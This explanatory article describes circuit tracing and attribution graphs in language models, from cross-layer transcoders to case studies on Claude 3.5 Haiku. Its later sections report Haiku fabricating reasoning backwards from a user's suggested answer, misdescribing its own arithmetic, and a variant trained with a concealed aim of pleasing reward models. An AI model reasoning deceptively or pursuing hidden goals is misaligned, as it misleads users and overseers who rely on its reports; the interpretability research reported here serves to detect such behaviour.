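# Circuit tracing and attribution graphs in language models

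## What is a circuit in a language model, and what are its parts?

Circuit tracing is a method for finding the internal steps a language model takes from a prompt to an output. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to describe the computations inside neural networks in terms a person can follow. In this field, a circuit is a set of parts inside a model, and the connections between them, that together produce some behaviour. The AI company Anthropic published the method in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method and tries it on a small research model, and a companion paper applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model the company offered to the public.

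Circuit tracing replaces part of the model with a more readable substitute, then draws an attribution graph for each prompt to show how the substitute's parts affect one another. The results therefore depend heavily on the choice of parts. The model's own neurons, the obvious candidates, turned out to be hard to interpret, and most of the techniques described below work around this problem.

### Inside a transformer

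Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, the stream is the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added.

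The model alternates between attention layers and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. Attention layers move information between token positions. Their weights, called attention patterns, set how much each position draws on each earlier one. MLP layers process each position separately. An MLP layer multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, multiplies by another matrix and adds the result back to the stream. The numbers between the two matrix multiplications are the neurons. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A higher score means a more probable next token. After the prompt `The opposite of "hot" is "`, the highest logit should belong to "cold".

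Layers only add to the residual stream, so we can measure how much each addition raises a particular logit and sum the contributions. Nonlinear steps, mainly in the attention patterns and the neurons, break this additivity. Circuit tracing holds the attention patterns fixed and focuses on the neurons.

### From neurons to features

The idea of a circuit comes from research on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied the connections between neurons in vision models and found that some of these connections formed meaningful algorithms. Some neurons detected curves and others detected dog heads in any pose, and the weights between such neurons made sense. They proposed that networks contain meaningful features, that interpretable circuits connect these features, and that similar features and circuits appear in different models. They also found neurons that responded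 to both cars and dogs.

Elhage and colleagues applied the programme to language models the following year, studying transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers. They wrote that they had had "much less success in understanding MLP layers so far" and regarded this as a major weakness.

But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. A diagram that runs through such a neuron explains little, because the neuron's activity does not show which of those things it is responding to. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) also point out in *circuit-tracer* that neurons often have slightly non-zero activations, which makes it hard to tell when one is really active.

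The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. This is geometrically plausible because a space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles. If each concept has its own direction and only a few concepts are present in any one passage, they interfere little with each other. Space in the residual stream is also scarce. Elhage and colleagues estimate that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers up to that point outnumber the stream's dimensions a hundred to one.

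If the hypothesis holds, the model represents these concepts as directions rather than as neurons, and a search for directions that are seldom active might recover them. Sparse autoencoders, which interpretability researchers brought to language models in 2023, do this search. An encoder turns a vector from inside the model into a much longer list of numbers, often 32 times as long or more, almost all of them zero. A decoder then rebuilds the original vector from the nonzero numbers. Each entry in the list is a feature, a learned unit that is active on few inputs and often matches a concept a person can name. Researchers use their own judgement to name a feature, based on the texts on which it is most active and the output tokens it promotes.

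### From states to computations

A sparse autoencoder decomposes a model's state at one point into features. A circuit needs to show how those features give rise to features at the next point, which is difficult when an MLP layer lies between them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain that an autoencoder feature is usually a combination of a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing it through the layer either produces an intractably large circuit or fails to separate what holds for one input from what holds in general.

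Their answer was the transcoder, a trained network of sparse features that imitates what an MLP layer does to its input. It has the same encoder and decoder as an autoencoder but a different target. Given what goes into the MLP layer, it must predict what comes out. The features then stand in for the neurons, and the path from one feature to a later one no longer runs through an unreadable layer. Apart from what attention carries, the strength of the connection is a fixed number: the inner product of the vector the earlier feature writes and the vector the later feature reads. (Not everyone now accepts that neurons had to go, and Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, make a case for using them after all.)

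### The cross-layer transcoder

Ameisen and colleagues used a variant of the transcoder called the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each CLT feature takes its input at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers.

Write $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream where layer $\ell$ reads it. The encoder computes the feature activations $a^{\ell}$ at that layer:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

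Each row of the matrix $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ is one feature's encoder direction, and the product measures how far the residual stream points in that direction. JumpReLU then applies a threshold learned for each feature, setting values below it to zero and leaving values above it unchanged. With a threshold of 2, an input of 1.9 gives 0 and an input of 2.1 gives 2.1.

The decoder then builds $\hat{y}^{\ell}$, an imitation of the true MLP output $y^{\ell}$, from the features of that layer and every earlier one:

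$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The imitation of layer 5, for example, adds up contributions from features at layers 1 to 5. A layer-1 feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to, so a single activation can affect layers 2 and 9 differently.

Training minimises the sum of two quantities. One is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the imitation and the real output, added up over the $L$ layers:

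$$L_{MSE} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left\| \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \right\|^2$$

The other is the sparsity penalty, which charges for every active feature:

$$L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left( c \cdot \left\| W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \right\| \cdot a_i^{\ell} \right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of features per layer, and $W_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ is feature $i$'s decoder vectors joined end to end. Tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, and $c$ controls how quickly. A strongly active feature therefore adds about $\lambda$ to the penalty however strong it gets, so the penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features. Multiplying each activation by the length of the joined decoder vector stops training from reducing the penalty by shrinking every activation and enlarging the decoders to compensate.

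Raising $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse imitation, but the number of active features is hard to predict. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cross-Layer TopK* that reaching a chosen level of sparsity with JumpReLU takes repeated training runs, which require a lot of compute at this scale.

### How good is the imitation?

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes on two models, an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The results of the largest run on each model are below.

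| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features, all layers together | 10 million | 30 million |
| Normalised reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Average active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |

In both cases fewer than one feature in 100,000 is active on a given token, which makes it possible to read the result. But the imitation of Haiku has nearly twice the error of the other, despite having three times the features. The error also varies by layer. Zhuo and colleagues trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers, and found the middle layers much the hardest to imitate. When they allowed ten active features per token in every layer, the unexplained share of the variance was 5 to 12% in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Letting each token's 360 active features be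 distributed unevenly across the layers lowered the average over all layers only from 27.6% to 27.1%.

A stricter test is to run the replacement model, which is the original model with its MLP layers replaced by transcoder features. Each layer then has to work with the slightly wrong outputs of the layers before it. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test used only prompts where the original predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence, which excluded easy tokens that would have raised the score. Per-layer transcoders did worse. A 50% match is far above chance for a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, but the replacement model still disagrees with the original half the time on such prompts. No equivalent figure is reported for Haiku.

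### One layer or many

Per-layer transcoders, one for each MLP layer, are simpler. Ameisen and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on the 18-layer model, with 10 million features each, and compared the resulting graphs. On one prompt, an analogy about capital cities, the average path from the prompt's tokens to the output was 2.3 steps long with the CLT and 3.7 with the per-layer transcoders.

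Repeated amplification accounts for much of the difference. In many transformers the residual stream grows in magnitude from layer to layer, so information becomes a smaller share of the stream unless later layers keep amplifying it. Per-layer transcoders represent each round of amplification as a new feature. On the prompt `Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:` they produced a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features at layer 1. The CLT's graph is easier to read, but the original model may well perform the steps that the CLT skips. The per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the CLT's graph did not show.

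The other comparison uses the replacement score, which measures how much of a graph the features account for. An attribution graph also contains error nodes, which represent the parts of MLP outputs that the transcoder failed to reconstruct. To compute the score, one takes the absolute strengths of each node's inputs and scales them to sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the scaled strengths along it. The replacement score is the share of the total strength of paths to the output that comes from paths starting at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. Suppose the output gets 0.7 of its input from one feature and 0.3 from an error node, and that feature gets 0.8 from tokens and 0.2 from another error node. The score is then 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56.

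On the prompt `Examiner interviews are available via`, which continues with "telephone", the CLT's graph scored 0.61 and the per-layer graph 0.37. The completeness score is more lenient, since it measures only the share of each important node's direct inputs that is free of error, and on it the two graphs were almost level at 0.80 and 0.78. So the CLT's advantage on this prompt came from unbroken chains from prompt to output. All these numbers are for single example prompts, but the CLT also scored higher on average over a larger set of test prompts. Moving from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders brought a bigger gain than any other change Ameisen and colleagues tried.

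### What it costs

Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) needs a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. In a model with L layers, a CLT therefore has roughly L/2 times as many decoder parameters as per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features. Ameisen and colleagues still judged CLTs at least as efficient, because they need far fewer features to reach a given quality. For Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, they estimated that training a CLT with 2 million features on 1 billion tokens would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. For the 9-billion-parameter version, with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, the estimate was about 3,844 hours.

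Those figures assume well-tuned software. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) report actually training a CLT with open-source code, on the still smaller Llama 3.2 1B. Training about 1 million features on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 chip-hours. That is about two thirds of the Gemma estimate, for half the features and under a third of the tokens. Even so, a university group can afford it. A CLT for a frontier model would cost much more, and the money has to be spent before anyone can use it to trace a circuit.

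### What it is for

Elhage and colleagues compared the work to turning a compiled program back into source code, and hoped it might help anticipate safety problems in models not yet built. The *Reverse engineering* entry in the 2025 Shallow Review, Arb Research's annual survey of technical AI safety, covers any attempt to break a model into interacting components, describe what they compute and check their causal effects. The entry describes the argument that with such a "circuit diagram", researchers could predict how a model will act in new situations, audit its alignment (whether its aims are the ones its developers intended) with high confidence, and change its goals or mechanisms safely. It also lists critiques, several of which doubt that interpretability can deliver this. It puts the effort at the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers for reverse engineering as a whole, which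 includes circuit tracing. This estimate is rough because the surveyors spent only about two hours on each entry.

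## How is an attribution graph built and tested?

An attribution graph describes how a model processes a single prompt. Researchers build it from a version of the replacement model fitted to that prompt alone, because the general version differs too much from the original model.

### Fitting the substitute to one prompt

The researchers first run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, MLP outputs and normalisation denominators. (A normalisation denominator is the number a transformer divides the residual stream by before passing it to a layer.) They then build the local replacement model. It has transcoder features in place of neurons, as before, but uses the recorded attention patterns and denominators as constants. At every layer and token position, it also adds back the reconstruction error, which is the true MLP output minus the transcoder's output. If one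 entry is 5.0 in the true output and 4.6 in the transcoder's, the error term adds 0.4 to that entry.

The local replacement model reproduces the original model's output exactly because the error terms supply whatever the transcoder misses. The match is therefore not evidence of a good transcoder, since even one that produced only zeros would give the same result. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also points out that the error terms are specific to one input, so the match does not carry over to other prompts. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it further away.

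Freezing makes the direct effects between features linear. An attention head computes an attention pattern, which is nonlinear, and copies information between positions using fixed matrices, which is linear once the pattern is known. Elhage and colleagues named these the QK circuit and the OV circuit. With the patterns and denominators held constant and transcoder features bridging the MLP layers, the only nonlinearity left is the threshold inside each feature. Doubling a source feature's activation doubles its direct contribution to a later feature's input. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already noted that copying steps and transcoders form a strictly linear graph for a given input, without approximating any nonlinear function.

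### Nodes and edges

The graph has four kinds of nodes. Embedding nodes represent the prompt's tokens, and output nodes represent the most likely next tokens. A feature node represents one feature active at one token position. Error nodes have no incoming edges, because the method cannot explain where the errors come from.

The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is the source's activation times a weight:

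$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The weight is a sum over all linear paths from source to target. At each layer a path either stays in the residual stream at its current position or passes through an attention head, perhaps to a later position. Each pass through a head multiplies the vector by the head's copying matrix and by the recorded attention weight. For a cross-layer feature the sum also covers every layer the source writes to before the target reads:

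$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{\ell \to t}\; W_{enc,t}$$

Here $J_{\ell \to t}$ is the matrix that sums all the paths from layer $\ell$ at the source's position to the target. Embedding and error nodes have no activation, so their edges consist of the weight alone. One backward pass through the frozen model gives all the edges into a target, so the compute needed to build a graph grows in proportion to the number of active features.

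The edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. In this invented example, the target has a threshold of 1.0:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge | Share of absolute total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 63% |
| Feature 2 | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 21% |
| Error node | | | 0.3 | 16% |

The target feature receives an input of 1.1 and is active. Without feature 1, its input would be −0.1 and it would be inactive. Without the error node, its input would be 0.8 and it would also be inactive, so in this example an uninterpretable node is necessary for the feature to be active.

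### Influence and pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, most of which hardly matter. Ameisen and colleagues find the important ones by measuring indirect influence, which includes effects that pass through other nodes. As with the replacement score, they multiply the shares along each path. If the target above supplies half the input to an output node, feature 1's influence along that path is 0.63 × 0.5, or about 0.32.

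Let $A$ now stand for the matrix of all these shares. Its square holds the influence of every two-step path, its cube that of every three-step path, and so on. The sum has a compact form:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Each node's importance is its total influence on the output nodes, weighted by the model's probability for each output. By default, pruning keeps the most important nodes that together carry about 80% of the influence, and then the edges that carry about 98% of the remaining influence. This usually leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. The choice of node threshold is subjective. For one acronym prompt, raising it from 80% to 95% increased the graph from 55 nodes to 236 and its completeness score from 0.70 to 0.87.

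The shares ignore sign, so a node that suppresses the answer can rank as high as one that promotes it. Because the graph contains only active features, it omits any feature that others have turned off, even when that feature's inactivity explains the output.

### From "Digital Analytics Group" to "DAG"

A pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues show how they read such a graph, using the example prompt `The National Digital Analytics Group (N`, which the 18-layer research model completes with the single token "DAG".

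The three main paths to the output start at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word promote features that favour its initial in the correct position, such as "say D_" or "say _A". Those promote "say DAG" features and the output itself. Other features, active inside acronyms or after an opening N, also contribute. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly through its effect on the attention patterns, which are held fixed in the graph.

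Each of these labels covers several features. Three features are active on "Digital", for example, and they respond to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters here, so the researchers merge the three into a supernode, a group of features that play a similar role on a prompt. Merging is needed because features are often narrower than their labels. When Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", they found no single "say 'during'" feature that was active on all twelve.

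### Testing the graph on the original model

An attribution graph describes the substitute model, so it provides hypotheses about the original model. Researchers test these hypotheses with interventions, in which they change the activations of chosen features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph implies.

On the acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues reversed one supernode at a time by multiplying its features' activations by −1. Reversing the features for a word suppressed the features for its initial. Reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also suppressed the "say DA_" supernode, as the graph implied. But reversing "say _A" barely affected the output. That supernode has only one feature, compared with six in "say D_", and its activation had to be multiplied by −5 to produce a visible effect.

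Cross-layer features complicate these tests because each one writes to many layers. If a feature writes to layers 2 and 3 and a researcher adds a change at both, the researcher may count part of the effect twice, since the change at layer 2 can itself alter what layer 3 computes. To avoid this, constrained patching fixes the MLP outputs across a chosen range of layers. The researcher calculates in advance what those outputs would be if only the chosen features changed, then holds them at those values. After the last layer of the range, the MLP layers run normally, though the attention patterns stay frozen throughout. This method leaves out knock-on effects inside the range. Iterative patching captures them by recomputing the features within the range, but its errors cascade.

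With attention frozen, the direct effect of feature A on feature B follows almost automatically from the linear setup, so some agreement between graph and intervention is expected. It is more informative to check whether suppressing A also weakens a feature C that depends on B, and then the output token. Ameisen and colleagues also chose, for each supernode, the layer range that suppressed the output most, which favours the graph. The acronym results therefore support the broad outline of the three paths more than the exact strength of any edge.

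### Automating the grouping

Ameisen and colleagues grouped features into supernodes by hand. They tried clustering the features automatically, by their decoder vectors or by their edges, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) cites an estimate that fully annotating a graph takes a researcher one to two hours. Patel and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5 mini, instead, which cost about $0.05 for a heavily pruned graph and $0.60 for one with around 585 features.

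Patel and colleagues' pipeline first has a language model describe each feature from the texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes. The model then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and merges, renames or drops groups. Patel and colleagues used two tests to compare the results with human annotations of 15 graphs from Gemma 2 2B. In the first, a language model was given a group's description and had to pick which one of ten features belonged to the group. In the second, it had to pick which five of ten texts activate the group.

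| Groups made by | Finds the feature | Finds the texts | Features per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| Pipeline, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| Pipeline, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| Chance (random grouping) | 22.1% | 54.7% | |

The first test favours the pipeline, which forms its groups from the same kind of descriptions that the test uses. People also group features by their role in the mechanism, and two features with the same role may have quite different descriptions. On the second test, the pipeline and the human groupings scored about the same.

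A more telling test used 100 prompts such as `The capital of the state containing Dallas is`, where the model has to infer Texas before it can answer Austin. The pipeline found a group of features for the intermediate place in 97 of them. In two others it missed the relevant features, and in the last the pruned graph contained no such features. Zeroing these groups lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling them raised it. On arithmetic prompts, though, the labels were too coarse to show the structure already known from other work. The pipeline also does not use the graph's edges or the position of each feature, which people use when they annotate.

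Other automated methods use more than descriptions. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) groups features by how they respond to a set of related prompts, and *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) clusters neurons by their attribution patterns. Automated annotation also makes it practical to search for interesting graphs. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences and had a language model pick ten for review. They found two of the ten interesting.

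### What frozen attention hides

Attribution graphs show what information moves between token positions, but not why attention heads moved it, which is the main question for many prompts. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes `I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt` with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from "Sally" features on the earlier word to the output, which shows that the model produced "Sally" because the word was in the prompt. The graph doesn't show how the heads came to attend to that word rather than any other, although researchers had worked out the basic mechanism years earlier in much smaller models.

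Attribution graphs also miss a key step when a model answers multiple-choice questions. Asked when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, Haiku answers B. The graph traces this answer to features on and just after the letter B in the list of options, but it doesn't show how the model singled out 1945. Ameisen and colleagues called their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases because of this limitation.

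### Tracing attention

A partial repair came four months later, from Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. For each pair of positions, a head computes a score from the residual stream at the query position, which receives information, and at the key position, which supplies it:

$$\text{score} = x_q^{T}\, W_{QK}\, x_k$$

$W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix for each head. If we write both streams as sums of features, with activations $a_i$ and $b_j$ and directions $f_i$ and $g_j$, the score splits into a term for each pair of features:

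$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j \left(f_i^{T}\, W_{QK}\, g_j\right) + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

A large positive term means that this pair of features increased attention to the key position, and a negative term means that the pair reduced it.

Researchers also need to know which attention heads carried each edge of the graph. This is hard to compute with transcoders because the number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues switched to sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans a single layer and they can list each head's contribution to it. But with this method, effects through the MLP layers are no longer linear, and an edge may hold only for the prompt being studied.

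On the Aunt Sally prompt, the relevant attention heads responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. Earlier heads had marked "Sally" as a word that follows "Aunt". When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on the key side of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. They had to suppress these features in roughly 3 to 10% of all heads, possibly because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending.

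On the World War II question, attention heads attended to option B because "correct answer" features were active on it. They attended to it more strongly when other features indicated that a multiple-choice answer was due. It is only partly clear how the "correct answer" features arise, because error nodes obscure the inputs from other tokens.

The method also revealed, unexpectedly, that Haiku has one set of attention heads that attend from a stated colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another set that do so when they clash. Haiku did not appear to work out the banana's colour and then compare it with the stated one. When it was asked whether a banana is yellow, replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side of these heads was enough to flip the answer from "Yes" to "No".

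The final attention pattern depends on how the scores at all positions compare with one another, and Kamath and colleagues still have no automatic way to find the suppressed alternatives that mattered.

### Wrong answers under harm pressure

For Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Goel, Gurnee and colleagues used the same approach to study why a model gives wrong answers to people who say they mean harm. They wrote 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, and Haiku answered all of them correctly. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance.

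The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases, so the model still represented which option was correct. But the attention heads that normally attend to the right answer no longer did so reliably. The researchers traced this to a query feature labelled "refuse and redirect", which is active where a model declines a harmful request and offers something else. Together with "harm detection" features on the key side, it lowered the attention scores. Suppressing only the "refuse and redirect" feature brought accuracy back to 93%.

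If harm features on the right answer drive attention away from it, weakening them there should help, but it did not do so consistently. Strengthening them on the wrong answer did raise accuracy, to 81%. Goel and colleagues suspect that the model represents harm across many features and layers. They present these findings as preliminary, like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

### What is still hard about attention

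These studies name heads by what they do on a particular kind of prompt, which can mislead. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool for viewing a head's behaviour across a wide range of text and used it to re-examine one of the multiple-choice heads. None of the texts where the head was most active were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to carry forward whatever content the model has marked as relevant, such as the sentiment of a review or the next speaker in a dialogue. The researchers' best guess is that this is one general behaviour, but they could not describe it precisely enough to test.

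Other heads do several unrelated things. Earlier work had linked one of them to the width of lines of text, but it also connects the pieces of long words and the two tokens of years such as 1776. Attributions on single examples suggested that it handled every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tested each year, strong attention stopped at 1986.

Luger and colleagues also suspect that some behaviours are spread over several heads, much as superposition spreads concepts over neurons, but they know of no confirmed case in a real language model. Even a well-isolated unit of attention might be hard to interpret, because a head can match many query directions against many key directions at once, whereas a transcoder feature reads one direction and writes to one set of outputs.

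Researchers are already trying to do for attention what transcoders do for MLP layers. The research group OpenMOSS has added attention features to the attribution graphs of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, now displays them with the feature pairs behind each attention score. But Luger and colleagues point out that this method and similar ones allow each attention feature to write in only one direction. A behaviour such as copying needs a different direction for each word copied, so it ends up spread over many features.

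## What have attribution graphs shown about how models work?

The best-known results come from a single model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They chose to publish cases where the method worked, and they got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each case is therefore evidence that the model uses a mechanism on a particular prompt, but much weaker evidence about how common that mechanism is.

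### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes `Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is` with "Austin", at 98% probability. It could work out the state and then its capital, or it could have memorised a similar sentence. The attribution graph contains both routes. In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals in general. The "Texas" features and these capital features jointly promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin".

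To test the two-step route, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features and activated features for another place, which they took from the graph of a similar prompt. If Haiku uses the intermediate step, its answer should change to the new place's capital.

| Features swapped in | City in the source prompt | Strength | New top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2× | Sacramento (97%) |
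| Georgia | Savannah | 2× | Atlanta (78%) |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8× | Victoria (92%) |
| China | Shanghai | 8× | Beijing (66%) |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople (93%) |

All five swaps worked, though the places outside the United States needed a much stronger intervention. This is better evidence than suppression alone, because suppressing features can damage a model in many ways, and such damage is unlikely to produce "Constantinople". The swaps don't show how much the shortcut normally contributes.

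### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku's most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected Haiku to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

The graph suggested that Haiku chose the rhyming word before writing any of the second line. At the line break, features for the sound of "it" activated features for the words "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line and "like" partway through, which sets up a comparison that can end in a noun.

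When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the second line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". So the planned word affected how Haiku built the line as well as how it ended. In another test, they suppressed both candidates and injected a "green" feature, and 73% of the resampled lines ended in "green". The injection worked only when they made it at the line break.

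The researchers then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One couplet about a chatbot ended with the line "Who loved to chat like a rabbit." These tests show that Haiku can compose a line that leads to an injected word. It is less clear whether Haiku usually chooses a word in advance itself, since the researchers found planned-word features in only about half the poems they examined. The transcoder may have lacked the right features for the rest, or Haiku may not always plan.

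### Adding 36 and 59

On the prompt `calc: 36+59=`, the graph splits into two parallel paths. In the approximate path, features that respond to numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. In the other path, which deals only with the last digit, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the two paths give 95.

The last-digit step works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and Haiku uses the same entry in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. For example, the "6 plus 9" feature is active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. The journal was founded in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

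When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as taught in schools. But the graph for the 95 in that conversation had the same features as before, so this explanation did not describe how Haiku had computed the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to add.

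### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Haiku declines to answer when asked which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays, but it answers "Basketball" for Michael Jordan. The graphs suggest that refusal is the default, rather than something an unfamiliar name triggers. Features that are active in any conversation with the assistant promote a group of "can't answer" features. Nothing suppresses that group when the question is about Batkin, but "known answer" features suppress it when the question is about Jordan.

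Activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt cut the probability of a refusal from 99.7% to 9% and made "Chess" the most likely answer.

This circuit may also explain one kind of hallucination (a false answer that a model presents as fact). When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Some "known answer" features were weakly active on his name. Haiku probably recognised the name, which was enough to weaken the default refusal, but could not match him to a paper. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, Haiku declined to name a paper.

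The account is incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt should have produced a refusal but did not, even at 20 times their normal strength. Many of the other interventions in this case also had to be very strong, which suggests that the researchers found only part of the mechanism.

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not match what they computed. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by asking Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5 and round down, a calculation it cannot do internally. In the prompt, the user also said they had worked it out by hand and got 4.

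Haiku wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, multiplied it by 5 and confirmed the user's answer of 4. The cosine is actually about 0.755, so the right answer is 3. In the graph for the digit 8, the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5 activate features for dividing 4 by 5, which promote "8". Haiku had worked backward from the user's answer to the cosine, though its text looked like an ordinary calculation. Suppressing any of these groups of features moved the output away from 0.8.

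A simpler check supports the same reading. When the researchers changed the suggested answer to 1, 2 or 3, Haiku gave the cosine as 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. When they replaced the cosine with the square root of 0.64, which Haiku could calculate, it gave 0.8 whatever the user suggested.

The researchers had a clear guess about what they would find when they chose these prompts, and they describe the example as somewhat artificial. It shows that researchers can use a graph to confirm a suspicion of dishonest-looking reasoning. Finding such reasoning without a prior suspicion is harder, and they did not attempt it here. The graph also doesn't show why Haiku attended to the user's answer, because the method holds attention patterns fixed.

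### A model with a hidden goal

For the last case, the researchers used a variant of Haiku that Marks and colleagues had trained to have a secret aim concerning reward models, which score another model's outputs during training. Marks and colleagues first trained Haiku on fictional documents they had written about an Oxford study that had found odd biases in reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to act on some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The variant also began to act on biases that this second stage had left out, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.

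Lindsey and colleagues trained a new cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on this variant. One feature represented the biases from the fictional study. It was active on all 100 short prompts formatted as a conversation with the assistant, whatever their topic. Without that format, it was active on only one of the same 100 texts, a request for a poem, and one of the biases concerns poems. Training had apparently tied the idea of reward-model biases to the assistant character itself.

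They then suppressed this feature and several related ones in three situations:

| Request | Biased behaviour | Normally | With the features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-line poem | Adds a rhyme about the poem | about 48% | 12% |
| A list of top law schools | Urges the user to call 911 | 42% | 6% |
| The same list | Urges the user to vote | 56% | 0% |
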